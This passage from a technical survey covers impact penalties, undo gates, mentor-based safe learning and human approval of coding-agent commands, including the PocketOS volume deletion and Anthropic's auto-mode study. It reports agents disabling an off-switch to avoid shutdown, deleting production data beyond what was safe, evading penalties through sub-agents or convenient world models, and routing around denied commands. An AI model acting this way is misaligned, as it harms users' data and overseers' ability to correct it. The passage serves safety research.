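Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are reward functions the agent isn't asked to pursue but must remain able to pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent can expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does its best at that goal. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) changes the reward to

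$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The fraction is the total change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, divided by what the agent could achieve by waiting.

The designer doesn't have to choose the goals carefully. In the gridworlds, a program generated them at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues infer that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, wrecking a factory's equipment makes it harder to do almost anything one might want to do there, including whatever the owner really wants.

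The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals after it is switched off, so if people are about to switch it off, disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve them. A penalty on losses alone would permit this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also hinders desirable changes.

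Turner and colleagues ran five tests, in which the agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP passed all five. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so the tests don't show that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states.

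The AUP agent that passed the off-switch test had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed because it compared acting with doing nothing for only one step. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the one-step comparison produces a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown produces a penalty of 250.

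### Deleting a volume under AUP

An agent can fix a stalled task by deleting a storage volume, for a reward of 1, or by a slower route that changes nothing else, for a reward of 0.6. Only one of the two auxiliary goals depends on the data in the volume. Each goal is worth 5 before the agent acts, and the penalty's weight is 1.

| | Agent knows the backups go too | Agent believes the backups survive |
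|---|---|---|
| Goal values after deletion | 0 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Penalty | 5/10 = 0.5 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Deletion, after the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slower fix | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Choice | slower fix | deletion |

The penalty protects the data when it is based on accurate beliefs, even though nobody labelled deletion as harmful, but it disappears under the false belief that contributed to the loss at PocketOS. The method still depends on knowledge of the dynamics, which is implicit in the value estimates.

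Making the agent uncertain about the backups doesn't help much either. If it gives them a probability $p$ of surviving, the first goal is worth $5p$ after deletion and the penalty is $0.5(1-p)$. Deletion then scores $0.5 + 0.5p$, which exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above 20%. An agent that is 75% sure it is about to destroy everything would still go ahead. The formula uses the average value, but a cautious designer could use the lowest plausible value instead, as the robust shields do with transition probabilities.

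The penalty also depends on the auxiliary goals. If there are ten goals worth 5 each and only one needs the data, the penalty falls to 5/50, or 0.1, and even a well-informed agent deletes the volume. Random goals protect the data only if enough of them depend on it. Goals chosen to protect the data work better, but whoever chooses them is in effect specifying what would be harmful to lose.

### SafeLife

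*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces SafeLife, a set of computer games for testing side effects in larger worlds. The games are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce complicated patterns that a single move can destroy. An agent walks around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, so it has no incentive to preserve them. The side-effect score compares the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted.

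Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there with one auxiliary goal, which no person chose. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, learned to reduce each view of the grid to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal. It trained on the real task with the penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps, as the penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

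The table compares AUP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, trained on the same tasks without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

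Surprisingly, AUP could both reduce damage and earn more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, which would not help an agent that already knew the best policy.

Another test used a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. Where nothing moved by itself, this often protected the green cells better than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward, because the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

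These are the best results for an impact measure in a complex environment, but they have several limits. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and they couldn't explain why. When they raised the final weight well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Nothing protected the green cells during the first 1.1 million steps, when the agent was learning the values used in the penalty.

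This penalty acts only during training, like the cost limit in constrained reinforcement learning. Turner has since added a note to the web post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which has the same title as the paper, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He now thinks that rewards mostly determine how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. On that view, the agent learns cautious habits rather than a goal of low impact.

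### When doing nothing is dangerous

Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing works poorly when inaction is harmful, as it is in a car on a winding road. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that an agent using the stepwise baseline might conclude that the least disruptive option is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues note that if doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define for tasks in general. An expert can write a safe default for a particular task, but is then supplying the knowledge of hazards that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

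Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that no existing baseline correctly treats offsetting, where an agent undoes a change it made earlier. For example, an agent going shopping opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door again. Shutting it is offsetting, and in this case it is desirable. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Lindner and colleagues propose a causal graph that separates the purpose of a task from the steps towards it, so that the agent may undo only the steps. This works for tasks with a clear end state, but someone has to supply the graph.

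In chaotic environments, small disturbances grow, so any action leads to a future unlike the baseline and the penalty is large for everything the agent might do. The designer can lower the penalty's weight until the agent acts, but then a changed weather pattern and a real disaster may receive about the same penalty. The designer could instead compare probability distributions over futures instead of single futures. If the weather is equally unpredictable with and without the agent's action, the two distributions are similar and the penalty is small. *SafeLife* uses a version of this to score agents, comparing averages over 1,000 successive states.

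### Change and harm

Lindner and colleagues' clearest objection is that how much an agent changes the world is not the same as how much harm it does. They describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases. The agent prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because a high weight makes the agent shut down the plant and a low weight still leads it to choose the toxic reaction.

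The usual reply is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reusing the values it has learned. The agent would then avoid interfering with those activities without needing a list of the ways it could. This may take much less work than labelling hazards one by one, but it still relies on knowledge about what matters to people.

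Naiff and Goel offer a better defence. They argue that impact is easier to specify than value because overestimating the impact of a harmless action only makes the agent less useful. People who disagree about whether an outcome is good may also agree that it is a big change, and a designer can count an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. A measure built this way would lean towards blocking actions. However, this defence applies to errors about which changes matter, whereas the error in the volume example was about what the action would do.

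Choosing the weight is also risky. The common advice is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be narrow, and a fixed step can skip it, taking the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the volume example, a well-informed agent deletes the data at any weight below 0.8, so a designer who lowered the weight from 1 to 0.7 in one step would lose the data.

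### Other agents and the agent's own model

An agent can also escape a penalty by building another agent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that this undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. Once the second agent exists, it carries on in both cases, so its effects cancel out. The original inaction baseline includes no second agent, so a measure of the state of the world still counts everything that agent does, but this baseline brings back offsetting. According to Naiff and Goel, measures of what the first agent itself is able to do remain vulnerable if they are meant to stop it from gaining power, because the power belongs to the second agent. Penalties on lost abilities are harder to evade this way.

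Naiff and Goel also stress that the agent computes its impact using its own model of the world, which is always imperfect. An agent under pressure to show low impact also has a reason to adopt a model in which its impact is low. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) concludes that impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they depend on observing the state. A coding agent sees the output of its commands but very little of what those commands do on other people's machines.

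### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several reviewers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. Nobody has to compute what the agent could achieve on an auxiliary goal. CCO also adjusts the weight while the agent works, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

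At each step the agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of them, $a_0$, is a conservative baseline such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. If $q_i$ is the score from reviewer $i$, the penalty for an action is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \lvert q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\rvert$$

and the program carries out the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

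$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is a step size. If both are 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The weight stays level when one step in ten is a violation, which is the target rate. The rule closely resembles the multiplier update in constrained reinforcement learning, but it works on an agent that is already trained.

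Overman and Bayati prove that after steps $0$ to $t$ the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the agent always picks the baseline. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals $\alpha$ plus $(\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. The weight can't climb more than one step beyond $\bar\lambda$, because from there on the agent takes the baseline action, the loss is zero and the weight falls. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, so distribution shift doesn't invalidate it.

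The guarantee is weak at first. With $\bar\lambda = 1$, a starting weight of 0, a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000.

Two further terms cover imperfect feedback. If the observed losses contain random noise of size $\sigma$ that averages to zero, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound grows by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{t+1}}$$

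If each loss becomes known up to $D$ steps late, the bound grows by $D/(t+1)$. Both terms shrink over time, but a consistent bias does not. If a detector misses half of all violations, the controller holds the observed rate at 10% while the true rate is about 20%, and no one can detect the difference from the record.

### Results on MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventure games that people have annotated for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Overman and Bayati used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as reviewers. The reviewers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The agent played one of the games, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, for 100 steps in each of ten runs.

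| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. At 15%, the agent earned slightly more than it did without a constraint, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The agent slightly missed the 5% target, probably because 100 steps are too few for the starting term to fade.

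The setup helped the method considerably. The games have no way to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the same counts provided the losses. In effect, every action had a hazard label before the agent chose, and a simple gate could have used those labels to block every avoidable violation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the controller keeps to its target, but weaker evidence that the reviewers can replace hazard knowledge.

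### What the controller needs

CCO requires a baseline action that is always harmless. If no such action exists, as may happen halfway through a database migration, the guarantee fails whatever the weight of the penalty.

It also requires that the reviewers score a harmful action differently from the baseline. If they all share the agent's belief that a volume is disposable, they may give deletion the same scores as a harmless step. The penalty is then zero, and no weight can stop the agent. If the scores differ only slightly, the weight must be large, because the weight that stops an action is its advantage in utility divided by its penalty. For the well-informed agent in the volume example, this weight is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

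Finally, someone has to observe the losses and be able to tolerate them. With both settings at 0.1, it would take nine deleted volumes to raise the weight from 0 to 0.81. If the reviewers noticed only a tenth of the difference, it would take 89. Starting with a high weight postpones the problem, because every harmless step lowers the weight until something goes wrong. The controller is set to a target rate of failure, which makes sense for rude emails or clumsy edits but not for a disaster that must never happen. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

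### Records of which tool calls can be undone

Other work from 2026 also addresses irreversible change, but it relies on a person to write down what each tool does rather than estimating irreversibility from values. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, though these labels are only hints.

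*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool declares one of four effects. A pure tool only computes, a read tool looks at the state, a write tool changes it in a way someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something nobody can undo. The category depends on the consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Each tool also lists the resources it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's actions and find every destructive call the user had not confirmed, without a person or model judging them.

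Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times on the main test set. Further training on EffectWorld examples raised its task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Its caution transferred less well. When the model couldn't see the declared effects, it learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names and confirmed much less often when those names changed. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions helped only a little, which is a reason to enforce the record from outside the model.

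*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does that with a gate. For each tool that changes anything, a person writes a record of how to undo the change. An exact inverse gets a score close to 1, as does an undo that works only under certain conditions, if those conditions currently hold. Partial compensation, such as a cancellation that costs a fee, gets a lower score. Using something up permanently or affecting the outside world gets 0. Before the agent acts, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate refuses the action if there is no complete sequence or the score is below 0.8.

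Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with the gate in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the two models that did best without the gate lost 0.07 and 0.12, while the other four gained between 0.11 and 0.18. In the shop, five of the six models did worse with the gate, one by 0.24. The gate seems to help agents that often make bad changes and hinder those that don't. Kang and colleagues caution that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the results don't show how many irreversible mistakes the gate stopped.

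If a record is missing, this gate refuses the action because the search finds no way to undo it. That is safer than AUP, where an agent is not penalized for a consequence it is unaware of. A wrong record is more dangerous than a missing one. At PocketOS, "the user can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours" was true of the dashboard but false of the API, and a gate with that record would have allowed the request. Records are also better suited to tools that each do one thing. A coding agent's main tool runs whatever command it is given, so its name doesn't indicate whether anyone can undo the result.

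## Asking a person before acting

A record of what each tool does helps only with tools that somebody has described. For any other action, an agent can try it and see what happens, or ask someone who knows. Coding tools routinely show the user a command and wait for approval. In theory, an agent with a reliable mentor can avoid disasters it has never seen, and in some settings it needs to ask less and less often, but people may not be reliable enough for this to work in practice.

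### Traps

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has observed indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trial has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it enters a trap, a state with no way back, and can never use what it learned.

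Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can't be trapped, either because it can get from any state to any other or because it is reset after each episode. Without this assumption, even a modest guarantee such as asymptotic optimality becomes dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some broad class, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is in. An agent in a trap meets this standard because all its actions are equally bad. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. He concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord.

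Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result of this kind for agents that must do well in any environment a computer could simulate. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again. Some possible environment behaves exactly like the real one so far, but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt.
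2. The agent's observations can't rule that environment out, and the agent has to do well there too. It therefore can't stop at ten attempts, or at any other number, as long as it keeps getting the chance.
3. If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, enough attempts make its destruction certain.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only by losing every real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to reach that point. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

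As a child, one of the three authors thought it just possible that he could fly if he jumped off something high enough. He was clearly right never to test this, but it meant giving up the guarantee that he would eventually act optimally. An agent that can't safely try everything has to give up the same guarantee.

### Small risks over many steps

That theorem concerns an infinite future, but small risks also accumulate over an ordinary task, as errors in a world model do. If each step is 99.9% safe, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

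Even an agent that steadily improves may not improve fast enough. Suppose its risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, and so on down to 1/1,001 at the thousandth. The average risk over those steps is about 0.65% and still falling. Learning theory usually judges an agent by its average error, and by that standard this one is doing well. But its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \dots \times \frac{1000}{1001} = \frac{1}{1001}$$

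or about 0.1%. When a mistake is irreparable, the total risk has to stay small, not just the average.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids disasters nobody has defined for it. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the model in which that plan has the lowest expected reward, and chooses the plan for which this reward is highest.

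Pessimism discourages an agent from trying anything new, so the agent also has a mentor, either a person or an existing safe policy, that chooses the action when the agent defers. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

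Their safety theorem covers any event that has not happened yet. The proof compares the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, no observation can tell the two apart, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. Causing the event is worth nothing in the twin, so the agent does something else, or defers if all its options look that bad. If the true model has prior probability $w$, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

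$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With $w$ at 1% and $c$ at 10%, a $\beta$ of 99.99% limits this chance to 10%, and a $\beta$ of 99.999% limits it to 1%.

No one has to label hazards, because the agent is cautious about everything unprecedented, whether harmful or not. But the true model has to be on the list, and the computation is far too large for any realistic list. The event must also be something a program could detect from the agent's own actions and observations. At PocketOS, "deleting a volume without looking up what it holds" would have qualified, but "deleting the production volume" would not have if nothing the agent had seen identified the volume. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so if the mentor had once deleted a disposable volume without checking, the theorem would no longer have covered unchecked deletions.

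### When questions can become rare

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help to avoid disaster. At each step, the agent faces a new situation and can either act or ask what a mentor would do. It never observes how risky an action was, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened. The aim is for the agent's total chance of avoiding disaster to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

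This aim is impossible in general. The proof places situations on a line and divides the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked a person.

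Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. A wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent has asked in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of the rest. Its chance of completing all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have faced no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows.

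Asking works better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples. Suppose the mentor is a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. Each answer narrows down that distance, which helps in every situation. Formally, the class of possible rules must have a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on the hardest cases.

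In the algorithm for this setting, the agent gives each candidate rule a weight and occasionally, at random times, asks the mentor a question to update the weights. At other times it picks a rule according to the weights, but acts on it only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise, it asks. Mistakes are then rare, and each one is small because the mentor has done the same thing in nearly the same circumstances. As the number of steps grows, the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

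This first result compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, even if the agent's own mistakes led to them. The 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues starts both in the same state and then lets them follow separate paths, with no resets. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent falls behind by all the reward the mentor collects from then on. The agent must also earn a high reward as well as stay safe. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking still fall to zero.

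Questions become less frequent very slowly when many numbers are needed to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers and $T$ steps, the bound on questions grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one number, 530,000 for ten and 930,000 for a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging volume it has deleted before would consider the situation familiar and not ask.

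### What the proofs assume about the mentor

| Proof | The mentor | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows one of the policies on the agent's list and never causes the catastrophe | The true model of the world is on the agent's list |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class and is almost always safe | Actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones |
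| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class and sets the standard for reward | The same, and the agent observes the full state of the world |

In all three, the mentor is always available and answers with the action they would take themselves. Coding tools instead show a person an action the agent has already chosen, and the person only approves or rejects it. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out. For example, an experienced administrator would not wipe a live database, but might approve an unfamiliar command that does.

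### People as blockers in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block catastrophic actions by agents learning three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level of *Road Runner*. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic move with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low to avoid missing catastrophic moves, accepting that it would also block some safe ones.

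Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, where the ways to die were more varied, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An agent that was heavily penalized for catastrophes but never blocked kept causing them. In *Pong*, this was because it kept forgetting how bad they were and had to relearn it.

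The conditions favoured the human overseers, who were two of the authors. They needed no skill at the games because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. In many real disasters, the decisive mistake comes much earlier. The Blocker for *Road Runner* also failed against an agent that found its weaknesses. Saunders and colleagues calculated that overseeing other Atari games with their implementation would take years of human time.

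In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people explore an environment on an agent's behalf instead of blocking its mistakes. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with apples to collect and, in one version, a cliff edge. A neural network learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. One contractor then spent ten hours rating scenes the network had predicted, so the agent could learn that falling was bad without having to fall.

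In the cliff version, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed at least 900 falls. All the remaining events were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent ate about two of the three apples, while the ordinary agent ate all three. With fewer recordings, the network's predictions gradually became worse. Extra ratings seemed to stop helping the agent after roughly 250.

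Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise an unsafe state or one close to it. They note that in some tasks there is no visible sign that danger is near. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. A command that deletes a database also shows no sign of danger before it runs.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that in human-in-the-loop robot training, the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method gives those jobs to a second agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

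### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

The largest test of human approval for coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands in manual mode. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow each action instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

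The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The people were not catching a different kind of danger.

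Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many.

Suppose an agent proposes a command that would do irreparable damage in 0.1% of its steps. With no check, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without running one. A reviewer who blocks 13.6% of such commands raises this chance to 42%, and a gate that blocks 89% raises it to 90%.

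There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Anthropic developed the classifier, ran the study, and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have known little about what the artificial project contained, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding their own servers, though people who know they are being evaluated usually pay more attention. The comparison also covers only misses, with no false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier. Even so, the artificial setting would have to distort the results a great deal to reverse such a large gap.

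### Approval in real use

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. By itself the figure is weak evidence, because almost all commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve almost all of them. When a reviewer's attention fades, more harmful commands get through, but so few commands are harmful that the record of approvals changes too little to reveal the lapse.

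Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore ask less often even when trust has not grown.

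Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

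Users engage more with some questions than with others. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a hazard, since they may reject plans for being clumsy or irrelevant rather than dangerous. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes before the work starts, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone.

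Most permission prompts require the user to approve an action without knowing what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

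Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from a command whether it is safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless alone but harmful because of the steps before it. At PocketOS, if a prompt had shown Crane only the deletion request, he could not have told from it that the volume held production data. Asking him would have obtained his authorisation, but he would have lacked the same information as the agent.

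A refusal can also leave unclear what the user objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that after a user denies a request, agents look for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful if the user objected to the particular command, but not if they objected to the goal itself.

Better prompts could help with some of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that they show whether the user could recover from the action. At PocketOS, that information would have been decisive if the prompt had described the API correctly. Approving a whole plan would reduce the number of questions, but a plan to repair a staging credential would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step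 to watching the work. Watching helps only if the user has time to interrupt, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Anthropic still uses people as a fallback. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who knows the system and sees only a few prompts may well do better than the testers. But fewer prompts alone would not be enough, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

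## Written rules enforced on tool calls

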